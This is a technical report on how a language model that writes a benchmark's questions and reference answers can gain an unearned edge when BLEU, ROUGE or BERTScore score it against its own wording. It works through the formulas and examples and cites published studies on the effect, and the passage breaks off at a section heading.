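# Self-preference bias when one model writes both the questions and the reference answers of a benchmark: BLEU, BERTScore and the alternatives

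## How the same model comes to write the test and sit it

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers test several models on the same questions and publish the scores, which readers use to choose a model or follow progress in a field. When the answers are free text rather than multiple choice, the rule usually compares them with a reference answer for each question. People once wrote the questions and reference answers by hand. Now a language model often writes both, and the same model is often among those tested.

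Self-preference bias is the part of a model's score that comes from having written or judged the test rather than from giving better answers. In this report, the author model is the model that wrote the questions, the reference answers or both, and a candidate model is any model that takes the test. Self-preference bias can arise when the author model is also a candidate.

### From source text to score

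GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, both wrote and answered questions for ClimaQA, a climate science benchmark (Manivannan, Jafari and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark draws on five graduate textbooks. Software picks a passage of about 2,000 characters at random, fetches related passages, and gives them all to GPT-3.5-turbo with instructions to write a question and its answer. Automatic checks discard some of the pairs, and climate scientists review the rest. The models being tested then answer the free-text questions in at most two sentences. They include GPT-3.5-turbo itself, its stronger successor GPT-4o, and open models such as Mixtral-8x22B.

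Three metrics compare each answer with the reference. BLEU and BERTScore are similarity metrics. BLEU counts the runs of words that the two texts share, and BERTScore compares their embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent words in context. For the third metric, which the team calls factual accuracy, another model (GPT-4o-mini) judges whether the answer supports or refutes the reference.

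One question is how Mars's distance from the sun affects its surface pressure. The reference answer gives a seasonal range, from 7.0 hectopascals in the southern winter, when the planet is farthest from the sun, to 9.0 in the southern summer. GPT-3.5-turbo's answer, that distance has no direct effect, got a BLEU score of 0.388. GPT-4o's answer, that warmth turns polar ice into gas and raises the pressure, was correct but got 0.253. BERTScore also ranked GPT-3.5-turbo higher, 0.880 to 0.865, but GPT-4o scored higher on factual accuracy, 0.980 to 0.175.

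Mixtral-8x22B, which wrote no part of the test, made the same mistake and got an even higher BLEU score, 0.403, so this item doesn't show that the author model benefited from having written the reference. It shows only that an answer can resemble the reference and still be wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo could contradict its own reference because it wrote the reference with access to the textbook but answered the question from memory.

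### Why developers let a model write the test

The most obvious reason to have a model write a benchmark is that it costs little. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) describes a generator, BenchMaker, that produces a test item in 0.40 minutes for about half a cent. Expert review adds to the cost, but reviewing a question takes less work than writing one.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) note in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* that within months of a new leaderboard's release, most models score near the top, so the test can no longer be used to distinguish them. Tests can also leak into training data. To avoid this, Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues (2026), in *BioPulse-QA*, built a biomedical benchmark only from drug labels, trial reports and clinical guidelines that appeared after the tested models' training data ended, and plan to update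 it as new documents come out. A team that had to write all 2,280 question-answer pairs by hand would struggle to keep the benchmark updated.

A model may also write the test because none exists. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the growing range of tasks that need a custom benchmark, and Xu and colleagues point to languages with so little labelled data that a human-made test may not be feasible. Behavioural tests are limited by researchers' time. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which a model invents the test scenarios and plays them out. The team conceived, refined and ran four such benchmarks on 16 models in a few days.

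A benchmark doesn't have to test the model that wrote it, but the models that can write a good test are mostly the ones readers want to see compared. Xu and colleagues wanted test texts in languages such as Bemba, spoken in Zambia, and Aymara, spoken in the Andes. They tried three open models, which could not write usable texts, and then turned to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which had led that year's main translation contest. Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *FinInteract*, likewise used GPT-5 to write ambiguous questions about company filings and then listed it among the candidates, where readers would have noticed its absence.

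### Three routes to a higher score

The wording effect is the gain an author model gets because it phrases its answers like its own references. Suppose a question asks why coastal towns have mild winters, and the author model writes the reference answer "The ocean's high heat capacity moderates coastal temperatures by releasing stored heat." When later tested on the same question, it answers "The ocean's high heat capacity moderates winter temperatures by releasing stored heat." A rival answers "Seawater cools slowly, so it keeps the nearby land warm." Both answers are right, but a metric that counts shared phrases will score the author model's much higher.

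The question effect is the gain an author model gets because it chose or phrased questions that suit it. A model that is good at algebra and poor at geometry, asked for a mathematics test, may write mostly algebra. Xu and colleagues found something similar in translation. They had each model write texts for translation into English, either alone or together with an English reference translation. When Gemini wrote only the Bemba texts, the translations scored 8.49 on MetricX, an automatic error score on which lower is better. When it also wrote the references, the score fell to 2.73. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model avoids writing what it can't translate. The same shift was slight for Claude (4.07 to 3.89). A text that is equally easier for every model gives the author no advantage, so only the part of the gain that rival models do not share counts as bias.

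The shared-error effect is the gain an author model gets from repeating a mistake that is also in its reference answer. For example, a question might ask what happens to a price that falls by 20 percent and then rises by 20 percent. If the author model stored "it returns to the original price" as the reference and later gives the same answer, it earns full marks, while a candidate that correctly answers "it ends 4 percent lower" loses them. Such errors are not rare in raw model-written tests. Manivannan and colleagues judged about 90 percent of their generated free-text pairs valid, so about one in ten was faulty before any repair or removal.

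Yuan and colleagues prove a small theorem about models that mark their own answers. Take T models, and let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to some question. If model i supplies the stored answer and later answers the question afresh, the two match with probability equal to the sum of p_i(y)² over all answers y. If model j supplied the stored answer, the probability is the sum of p_i(y)·p_j(y). Average the first quantity over all models and the second over all pairs, including each model's pairing with itself, and the difference is

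$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_{y}\bigl(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\bigr)^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

So on average self-labelling can't lower the score, and it raises the score whenever the models differ. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular author model gains, though. Suppose model A gives the first of two possible answers 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, while model B always gives the first. With their own labels they match 52 and 100 percent of the time, an average of 76, against 68 over all four pairings. But A would do better with B's labels (60 percent) than with its own. The theorem also doesn't depend on which answer is correct, and it covers only answers that either match or don't, as in a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't apply to BLEU, which gives partial credit.

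The same team splits the bias differently, into question domain, language style and wrong labels. Their "style" is the style of the questions, so it belongs to the question effect defined above. Their split has no counterpart to the wording effect because their benchmarks score which option a model chooses, not how that option is worded.

### A self-preference without a self

Researchers first used the term "self-preference" for the tendency of LLM judges, language models that grade or rank answers, to favour text they generated. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) gives "self-enhancement bias" as another name for it. This tendency may have little to do with a judge recognising its own text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and Takahashi, 2024) found that judges rated text more favourably than people did when the text was predictable to the judge, whether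 or not the judge had written it.

BLEU cannot favor its own output, because it is a formula that generates no text. If two candidates give the same answer, they get the same score. The bias arises because the reference and one candidate's answers come from the same model. If another model wrote the references, the advantage should pass to that model. BERTScore does use a neural network, but usually a small one that is not among the candidates, so the same reasoning applies.

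This suggests a definition of the bias that doesn't depend on anybody's preferences. S(candidate; question author, reference author) is the score a candidate gets under a fixed metric, given who wrote the questions and who wrote the reference answers. (The idea comes from Yuan and colleagues, who use different letters.) A is the author model, and H is an independent author, either people or an unrelated model. Bias is then the change in S when only authorship changes. The difference S(A; H, A) − S(A; H, H) keeps the questions and A's answers fixed and changes only the references, so it captures the wording effect and the shared-error effect together. The difference S(A; A, H) − S(A; H, H) changes who wrote the questions and captures the question effect.

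Raw differences have a flaw, since one author's test may simply be harder than another's, or its references so long that every candidate's BLEU score drops. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide the candidate's score by the average score of a panel of comparison models on the same test, and subtract the two ratios:

$$\text{bias}(A)=\frac{S(A;A,A)}{\text{mean}_k\,S(k;A,A)}-\frac{S(A;H,H)}{\text{mean}_k\,S(k;H,H)}$$

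Suppose model A scores 0.60 on its own test, where the panel averages 0.50, and 0.66 on a human-written test, where the panel averages 0.60. Dividing A's score by the panel average gives ratios of 1.20 and 1.10, so the bias is 0.10, even though A's raw score was lower on its own test. This calculation assumes that the two tests differ only in who wrote them. Yuan and colleagues found that some models had a negative bias and traced it to leaked tests. Those models had probably been trained on the human-written questions, which inflated their ratios on the human-written test.

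### Bias and merit

A strong model may write a test and deserve to come first on it, so first place is not evidence of bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates "recognized merit", where an LLM judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better, from "unearned credit", where it does so when that answer is worse. Even unearned credit may be confusion on a hard question. The researchers therefore replace the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model, and count as self-preference only the drop in how often the judge votes for the bad answer.

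Xu and colleagues found that each of their three models ranked itself first on average when it both wrote the test texts and graded the translations. At most one of the three can have deserved that rank. They estimate each model's merit from its rank on the other models' benchmarks, which is reasonable but not neutral, since those benchmarks have their own biases.

Writing a benchmark also doesn't guarantee a model the top score under a word-overlap metric. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers of BioPulse-QA, which Bhattarai and colleagues scored by word overlap, but GPT-o1 had the best combined score on drug labels and guidelines, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had the best on clinical trials. A model's score can still be inflated by a few points even if it doesn't come first. In this case, there was probably little room for wording to affect the scores, because the prompt told the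 models to copy exact excerpts from the document.

### Four arrangements

Model-written benchmarks differ in which parts the model wrote, and those parts determine how the benchmark can favor that model.

| What model A writes | Its score | Routes open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | S(A; A, H) | Question effect |
| References only | S(A; H, A) | Wording effect, shared-error effect |
| Questions and references | S(A; A, A) | All three |
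| Questions and references, and A also judges | S(A; A, A), with A as the scorer | All three, plus the judge's own self-preference |

In one of their conditions, Xu and colleagues had a model write only the questions, which were texts to translate, and scored the translations with MetricX, which needs no reference. It is less familiar for a model to write only the references. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people had asked on Reddit and had Llama-3.1-8B summarise the replies into reference answers. They then tested four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. It came first on BLEU-1, which counts single shared words, with 7.58 percent to Mistral-7B's 6.17 percent, but Mistral-7B led on BERTScore.

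Krishnappa and colleagues mention the possible bias and argue that it doesn't affect their results, because all four models show the same pattern of low word overlap and high semantic similarity. This supports their main finding but not Llama's rank, which they could have checked by scoring the same answers against another model's summaries. The wording effect may well be small here, since Llama wrote the references as summaries of a discussion and its test answers as direct replies of under 50 words. A later paper on the dataset, *RECOM* (2026), uses the community's own replies as the references instead.

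ClimaQA, BioPulse-QA and FinInteract all belong in the third row, but they differ a good deal in how exposed they are to self-preference bias. A ClimaQA reference is a sentence or two of the author model's prose, whereas a FinInteract reference is a figure such as $46.75 billion. Anyone can check that figure against the filing, and it leaves almost no room for wording to affect the score.

The published cases closest to the fourth row have no stored reference answer. In Gupta and colleagues' example benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.1 was the evaluator and Claude models were among those tested, but the judge scored each conversation directly, so no model could benefit from the wording of a reference. It can also be unclear which row a case belongs in. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers to GPT-5's questions. The two models are different but come from the same developer, so the grader's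 independence depends on how similar they are.

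## How BLEU rewards the author's wording

How much BLEU rewards the author model's wording depends on the BLEU formula and on how closely a model repeats itself from one occasion to the next.

### The formula

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced BLEU in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* as a quick, cheap substitute for human judges of translation. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes a precision pₙ, the share of the answer's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram is counted at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. If the reference contains "the" once, clipping lowers the one-word precision of the answer "the the the the" from 1 to 1/4.

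BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, the fourth root of their product. Precision alone would favour very short answers, so a brevity penalty lowers the score of any answer shorter than its reference. With c words in the answer and r words in the reference,

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\bigl(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\bigr)\cdot\bigl(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\bigr)^{1/4}.$$

Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

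### One question, two authors

Suppose the question is why people need booster vaccinations, and model A has stored the reference "boosters are needed because immunity from the first dose fades over time". When tested later, A gives the same sentence but with "declines" for "fades". Of its 12 words, 11 match. The changed word breaks two of the 11 two-word runs, three of the ten three-word runs and three of the nine four-word runs. The two sentences are equally long, so there is no brevity penalty, and the score is

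$$\left(\frac{11}{12}\cdot\frac{9}{11}\cdot\frac{7}{10}\cdot\frac{6}{9}\right)^{1/4}=0.35^{1/4}\approx 0.77.$$

An answer with "grows" in the same place also gets 0.77, although it is false, because BLEU does not measure what the new word means.

Model B answers "protection wanes after the initial shot so another one restores it". The answer is correct but shares only the word "the" with the reference. Its one-word precision is 1/11, and its two-, three- and four-word precisions are zero. BLEU multiplies the four, so the score is zero. On single words alone (BLEU-1), the answer scores 1/11 times a brevity penalty of 0.91, or about 0.08.

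If B's sentence is the reference instead, and B answers again with "drops" in place of "wanes", B's precisions are 10/11, 8/10, 7/9 and 6/8, and its score is 0.81. A's answers share only "the" with this reference, so their scores fall to zero.

| Answer | BLEU with A's reference | BLEU with B's reference |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct ("declines") | 0.77 | 0 |
| A, false ("grows") | 0.77 | 0 |
| B, correct ("drops") | 0 | 0.81 |

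The zeros depend partly on software settings. Most programs offer smoothing, which replaces a count of zero with a small number so that one missing match doesn't make the whole score zero. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, used a method from the NLTK software library that replaces each zero with 0.1. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, used a method from another program, sacreBLEU, that counts the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter and so on. Against A's reference, B's answer scores 0.017 with the NLTK method and 0.034 with the sacreBLEU one. A's score stays at 0.77 because it has no zeros to replace. The choice of smoothing method can therefore double the ratio of A's score to B's, which matters for any measure of bias that divides one score by another.

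The BLEU score also depends on whether a program scores each answer separately or the whole test at once. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for a whole test. It adds up the matches and the totals over all answers, then computes the four precisions and one brevity penalty from those sums. Many question-answering benchmarks instead average the scores of single answers. If a candidate gives A's near-copy on one item and something like B's sentence on another, the average without smoothing is 0.38 and the pooled score is 0.40. Pooling makes smoothing mostly unnecessary, since a large test nearly always contains some matching four-word runs. It doesn't remove the author's advantage, because the author still supplies most of those runs.

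### What ROUGE and chrF share with BLEU

ROUGE and chrF also compare the surface of two texts. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, even with gaps. Both usually combine precision with recall, the share of the reference that the answer covers. With A's reference, A's correct and false answers each get 0.92 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and B's correct answer gets 0.09 on both. The gap is about as wide as under BLEU, though ROUGE rarely gives a zero because it needs no four-word match.

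chrF counts runs of characters rather than words. It gives "booster" most of the credit for matching "boosters", where BLEU gives none, so it is more forgiving of different word endings. It has no way to match "shot" with "dose". BERTScore can, at least in part.

### Why a model matches itself

The booster example assumes that A repeats nearly its whole sentence. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much real models repeat themselves. It compared pairs of responses to the same prompt from five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). The average ROUGE-1 score, which measures single-word overlap, was 0.660 for two responses from the same model and 0.499 for responses from two different models. The average ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap of words in the same order, was 0.414 and 0.256. Scores for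 responses from the same model were therefore about a third higher on ROUGE-1 and about three fifths higher on ROUGE-L.

This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the wording effect, but it probably overstates the effect in a benchmark. Both responses in the experiment answered the same prompt, whereas a model that writes a benchmark, like GPT-3.5-turbo in ClimaQA, is usually given the source text when it writes the reference but not when it is tested. The experiment also used models from 2024 and measured ROUGE, not BLEU.

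One cause of the overlap is habitual phrasing. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network on 10,000 responses from each of the five models, and it identified the source of new responses correctly 97.1 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. A much simpler classifier that used only single words and word pairs was right 85.5 percent of the time. The simpler classifier's result is more relevant to BLEU, which also counts single words and word pairs. Characteristic phrases include "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

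Models also reuse templates. When the team blanked out the text and left only formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type, a classifier still identified the right model 73.1 percent of the time. The first word-piece of a response alone gave about 50 percent accuracy. In a benchmark, a model that opens both its reference answers and its own test answers with "According to the text" would match four words in a row on every item, even though those words don't address the question.

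Newer models are still recognisable, at least those of the largest developers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies. They asked five models which model had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98 percent or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies, the best of these models was right for only 35 percent of the texts. They rarely named the exact model, but that doesn't show that a company's models all write alike, since they had seen little text from models released after their own training.

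Sun and colleagues have better evidence on model families. Their classifier identified which of four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 wrote a response 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. It was far more accurate on unrelated models. This suggests that models in the same family write more alike, so if A writes the references, its relatives probably get part of the gain.

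A model can also pick up the author's wording in training. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two unrelated base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, their accuracy at telling the models' texts apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, where guessing would give 50. Desai and colleagues found that their three best detectors classified at least 89 percent of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, as Claude's. Anthropic has accused both models' developers of training on Claude's output. A benchmark with references by Claude might therefore favour Kimi K3 too, even though Kimi K3 did not write them.

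High accuracy at identifying a model doesn't show that the model gains much BLEU, because a detector can rely on a single habit that would hardly change the score, such as GPT's omission of the comma before "and" in a list. A model's wording is also less distinctive when it only edits somebody else's text. *Beyond Via* (2026) tested a classifier on scientific abstracts that different models had polished. The classifier was right about 80 to 90 percent of the time with two models to choose from and about 60 percent with four. Wording should also be less distinctive in references copied from a source document, as in BioPulse-QA.

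### Low variety, and its limits as an explanation

The overlap also arises because chat models vary their output less than people do. Tan and colleagues had six models write mathematics problems and comments on pupils' essays, and compared them with problems from a published curriculum and comments by teachers. They measured similarity with Self-BLEU, the average BLEU score between pairs of texts in one set, counting runs of up to three words. The models' Self-BLEU was 78 percent higher than the human writers'. Some of that gap may come from comparing one model with many people, since 61 teachers wrote the essay comments.

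Some models repeat their own wording more than others. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) generated 50 texts per prompt from each of 12 models, using about 5,000 prompts, and counted the word-level edits needed to turn one text into another. WizardLM-2-8x22B repeated itself most and GPT-4 least. The advantage BLEU gives a model's own wording should therefore be smaller when GPT-4 writes the reference answers than when WizardLM does.

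In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied the answers were from successive versions of the open model Olmo 3 during post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. The average distance in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in the two finished assistants, while the variety of n-grams held steady or rose. The assistants gave much the same content in different words, so post-training would help them more under a metric of meaning than under BLEU.

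This does not contradict Tan and colleagues, who compared assistants with people rather than with base models. The teams also used different measures. Karouzos and colleagues' measure gives a worse score for repeating a phrase within one text, whereas Self-BLEU counts only phrases shared between texts. Still, Karouzos and colleagues' result means that low variety of ideas is not enough to predict a high BLEU score, and that the habits of phrasing described above probably matter more.

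If all models wrote alike, the author's wording would give it no advantage. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported something close to this in *Artificial Hivemind*. Answers from different models to the same open-ended request had an average embedding similarity of 71 to 82 percent, and some shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request resemble each other anyway. Even pairs that expressed different ideas exceeded a similarity of 0.8 in 20 to 32 percent of cases. For the wording effect, the useful comparison is between two answers from one model and two answers from different models, all to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues made this comparison with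 ROUGE and found a clear gap.

The gap may be larger in languages with little training data. Xu and colleagues used chrF to compare the Bemba texts that Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude wrote for the team's translation test. Each model's texts were more similar to its own texts on other topics than to the other models' texts, by about 2 to 6 points on a 100-point scale. The team attributes this to the narrow set of patterns a model uses in such languages, and expects the effect to be small in languages with plenty of training data. These were texts to translate rather than answers, but a model with a limited range of phrasings would presumably reuse them in its answers too.

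### Length, temperature and the number of references

BLEU favors answers about as long as the reference, which helps the author if it tends to write answers and references of similar length. If A shortens its booster answer to "immunity from the first dose declines over time", the score falls from 0.77 to 0.36, partly through lost matches and partly through a brevity penalty of 0.61. A rival whose answers are usually half as long as the references gets at most 37 percent of the score its precisions would otherwise give. Writing more doesn't help either, because at most half the words can match in an answer twice as long as the reference.

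A word limit in the test prompt reduces this problem but doesn't control which words a model chooses. When Sun and colleagues asked four small open models for one paragraph of at most 100 words, their classifier's accuracy only fell from 96.3 to 93.0 percent. In Krishnappa and colleagues' Reddit benchmark, which had a 50-word limit, the reference author led on BLEU-1 but not on BLEU-4.

Very short references make BLEU erratic for every model. If a reference has five words and the author model changes the middle one in its answer, neither four-word sequence matches and the unsmoothed score is zero. The author model then gains a lot on items where it repeats its reference exactly and nothing on the others.

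Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely next word, and lowering it also increases the gain. Suppose that at temperature 1 model A writes "fades" 90 percent of the time and "declines" otherwise, while B has the opposite preference. If A wrote the reference, A's new answer matches it at that word 82 percent of the time and B's answer 18 percent. At temperature 0.5 the figures are 98 and 2 percent, and at temperature 2 they are 62.5 and 37.5 percent. Temperature has a larger effect on matches of several words in a row. If A chose each of four neighbouring words independently in this way, it would match all four 91 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, 45 percent at 1 and 15 percent at 2.

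Temperature may matter less than this suggests within the range that people normally use. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five temperatures between 0 and 1 had produced a response from Llama 3.1, and it was right only 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Jiang and colleagues went up to temperature 2, with a filter that removes very unlikely words, and still found that 61 percent of response pairs from the same model had an embedding similarity above 0.8. But embedding similarity measures meaning, so the n-grams could have changed a good deal. The risk is clearest at temperature 0, where the author model may reproduce its own references almost word for word if a team collects the test answers with the same prompt that produced the references.

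With several references, BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it appears in any of them, so the effect of adding a reference depends on who wrote it. If A writes a second booster reference that uses "declines", A's score rises from 0.77 to 1.0 and B's stays at zero. If B writes the second reference instead, A's score stays at 0.77 and B's rises to 0.81.

Human references can share a style too. Freitag and colleagues tested this on 22 systems that translated English news into German. They compared BLEU's ranking of the systems with that of human judges using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order. Tau was 0.72 with one standard reference, 0.76 with another, and 0.75 with both together. It was 0.79 with a single reference that a linguist had reworded as much as possible. Adding reworded references to the standard ones changed little, because the translations matched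 the reworded references in few places and most of those matches also occurred in the standard ones.

### The precedent in machine translation

Translation researchers faced this problem long before language models wrote benchmarks. One cheap way to make a reference is post-editing, in which a person corrects a system's translation. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) cites an earlier finding that BLEU works better with post-edited references, because every mismatch then points to an error. With an ordinary reference, a mismatch may be just a different way of saying the same thing. Ideally, though, editors would correct each tested system's output separately. If all systems are scored against one system's corrected output, the reference contains all of that system's acceptable phrases but not the equally acceptable phrases other systems used.

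*StalePO* (2026) measured how much of a system's wording remains after people correct its output, using 24,220 passages that an older system had translated from English into Hindi. The corrected text was closer to the older system's output than to that of a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, in 55.3 percent of cases, 2.3 times as often as the reverse. A version of GPT-OSS 120B trained to imitate the corrected texts scored 8.4 BLEU points higher than the original model on 5,000 test passages. *StalePO* warns that references made this way can reverse the true quality ranking.

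When experts correct the reference answers in a model-written benchmark, they remove mistakes, which reduces the shared-error effect. The wording effect remains unless they also rewrite the sentences.

Even references written entirely by people can favour one style. Human translators tend to follow the sentence structure of the original, which makes their German less natural than text originally written in German. In *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019) trained a model to make machine translations more natural. People rated the revised translations higher, but the BLEU scores fell.

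The 2020 study traced such reversals to the references. People gave a basic translation system 84.5 out of 100, the same kind of system with a naturalness step 86.1, and one trained on extra German text 87.8. With the standard reference, BLEU gave them 39.4, 34.6 and 37.9, which put the basic system first. With a reworded reference, BLEU ranked all three in the same order as people did, though the scores were only 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9. Among the seven best entries in the 2019 contest, the one people liked most was sixth by BLEU with the standard reference and first with the reworded one. The most common four-word matches with the standard reference were stock phrases such as the German for "he said", including the punctuation, while those with the reworded reference were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

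However, rewording doesn't always make a better reference. The 2024 study of reference quality compared human translations from four sources and found that metrics performed best with a standard professional translation. They did worse with the most expensive set, which was written by translation scholars. The scholars kept the meaning but often restructured the sentences, which made their translations harder to match with the systems' more literal output.

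## Why BERTScore reduces the wording effect without removing it

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a metric that gives credit for paraphrases BLEU misses, such as "consumers prefer imported cars" for "people like foreign cars". Because the metric compares meanings, it reduces the advantage a model gets from having written the reference, but does not remove it. BERTScore's scores lie close together, so the remaining advantage can still change a ranking.

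### From words to a score

The calculation uses a neural network such as BERT or RoBERTa, which produces an embedding for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. These networks learn by predicting hidden words in large amounts of text, so words that fit the same contexts get similar embeddings. The embedding also depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets a different one next to "river" than next to "loan". For English, Zhang and colleagues use embeddings from the 17th of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers, because middle layers agreed best with human ratings.

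The program then computes the cosine similarity between every token of the reference and every token of the answer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each token counts with the similarity of its closest match in the other text, and several tokens may share the same match. This is greedy matching. Recall is the average over the k reference tokens x, precision is the average over the m answer tokens y, and F1 combines the two:

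$$R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(x_i,y_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(x_i,y_j),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A model's score on a benchmark is usually its average F1 over all questions. If a question has several references, Zhang and colleagues compare the answer with each and keep the highest score.

Suppose model A's reference answer is "prices rose sharply" and model B answers "costs jumped". The similarities in this table are invented for illustration.

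| Reference word | costs | jumped |
|---|---|---|
| prices | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| rose | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| sharply | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The best matches for the three reference words are 0.91, 0.92 and 0.86, so recall is 0.897. The best matches for the two answer words are 0.91 and 0.92, so precision is 0.915. F1 is 0.91, whereas BLEU would give zero.

Now A answers "prices climbed sharply". The two repeated words match at perhaps 0.99, slightly below 1 because a neighbouring word has changed, and "climbed" matches "rose" at 0.96, so A scores 0.98. Both answers are correct, but A leads by seven points because it reused its own words. If A instead gives the false answer "prices fell sharply", with matches of 0.98, 0.93 and 0.98, it scores 0.96, which is still higher than B's score.

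### What still favours the author

Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations by similarity to their references, using BERTScore, BLEU and human ratings. One reference contained "to cut up to 30,000 jobs", and its translation contained "will reduce jobs up to 30.000". BERTScore ranked this pair 39th, BLEU 441st and human raters 119th. BERTScore did worse with looser paraphrases. It ranked the translation "In fact, several variables play a role" 446th against the reference "There are, indeed, multiple variables at play", while people ranked it 30th. A model that wrote "multiple variables at play" in both the reference and its test answer would have avoided this low ranking.

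Word order also affects BERTScore, because a token's embedding depends on the tokens around it. This helps BERTScore distinguish sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning. In another test, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of sentences in which swapped words can change the meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore gave a true paraphrase a higher score than a false one 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.7 percent for BLEU and 50 percent for guessing. But sensitivity to word order also favours the model that wrote the reference answers, if it builds its sentences the same way each time.

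Length and level of detail affect the score through precision and recall. If A's references always add a cause or an example, another model that answers only the question loses recall, because the extra reference words have no close match in its answer. A model that adds different details loses precision. On the Reddit benchmark, Gemma-2-9B had a precision of 85.6 but a recall of 81.2, which suggests that its answers left out much of what the references contained. A itself is likely to use a similar level of detail in its references and its benchmark answers.

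Formatting also affects BERTScore. The standard version matches punctuation marks as well as words, and it can give equivalent measurements a low score when their units or number formats differ. BERTScore ranked one translation 551st, although people ranked it 124th. The translation gave a man's height as "1,80 metres", while the reference gave it as "5ft 11in".

BERTScore's optional inverse document frequency (idf) weighting can reduce the gain from stock phrases. It gives a token that occurs in a share s of the references the weight −log s. If A opens every reference with "According to the text", those words get a weight of zero. But a word that A uses in one reference in ten still gets a weight of 2.3, a third of the 6.9 for a word that appears in one in a thousand. So idf removes the effect of the most mechanical templates but not of A's general vocabulary. It made little difference in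 Zhang and colleagues' translation tests, and they left it off for most of their experiments.

### How a false answer can beat a correct paraphrase

A one-word error costs little because the score is an average over all the words. Suppose a false answer has n words and differs from the reference in only one of them. If the changed word has similarity t to the original and the other words match almost perfectly, the score is about 1 − (1 − t)/n. A correct paraphrase whose words match at an average similarity of s scores about s. The false answer therefore wins whenever

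$$\frac{1-t}{n}<1-s.$$

With 12 words, as in the booster example, and s = 0.92, the false answer scores higher for any t above 0.04. In practice t is usually much higher, because opposites such as "rose" and "fell" occur in the same contexts and so have similar embeddings. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports an average BERTScore of 0.85 for translations with one critical sentiment error, and attributes this to the antonym problem.

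Zhang and colleagues' own examples include such cases. One reference mentioned a "lack of knowledge of the German language", and the translation changed German to English. Human raters ranked the translation 558th of 560, but BERTScore ranked it 131st, far above the correct sentence about several variables. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28 percent. That example came from a deliberate search for edits that BERTScore would score wrongly, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In *BackTrend* (2026), Zhou, Zhao and colleagues asked models to name early research directions that later became important. BERTScore rewarded shared vocabulary and phrase templates, and it ranked some of GPT-5.4's wrong predictions above correct ones.

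A single wrong word lowers a BERTScore only slightly, which also limits the shared-error effect. If A's reference contains a one-word mistake, a candidate that repeats the mistake scores only slightly higher than one that corrects it in otherwise identical words. A's advantage on such an item comes mostly from matching the other words.

### A narrow range of scores

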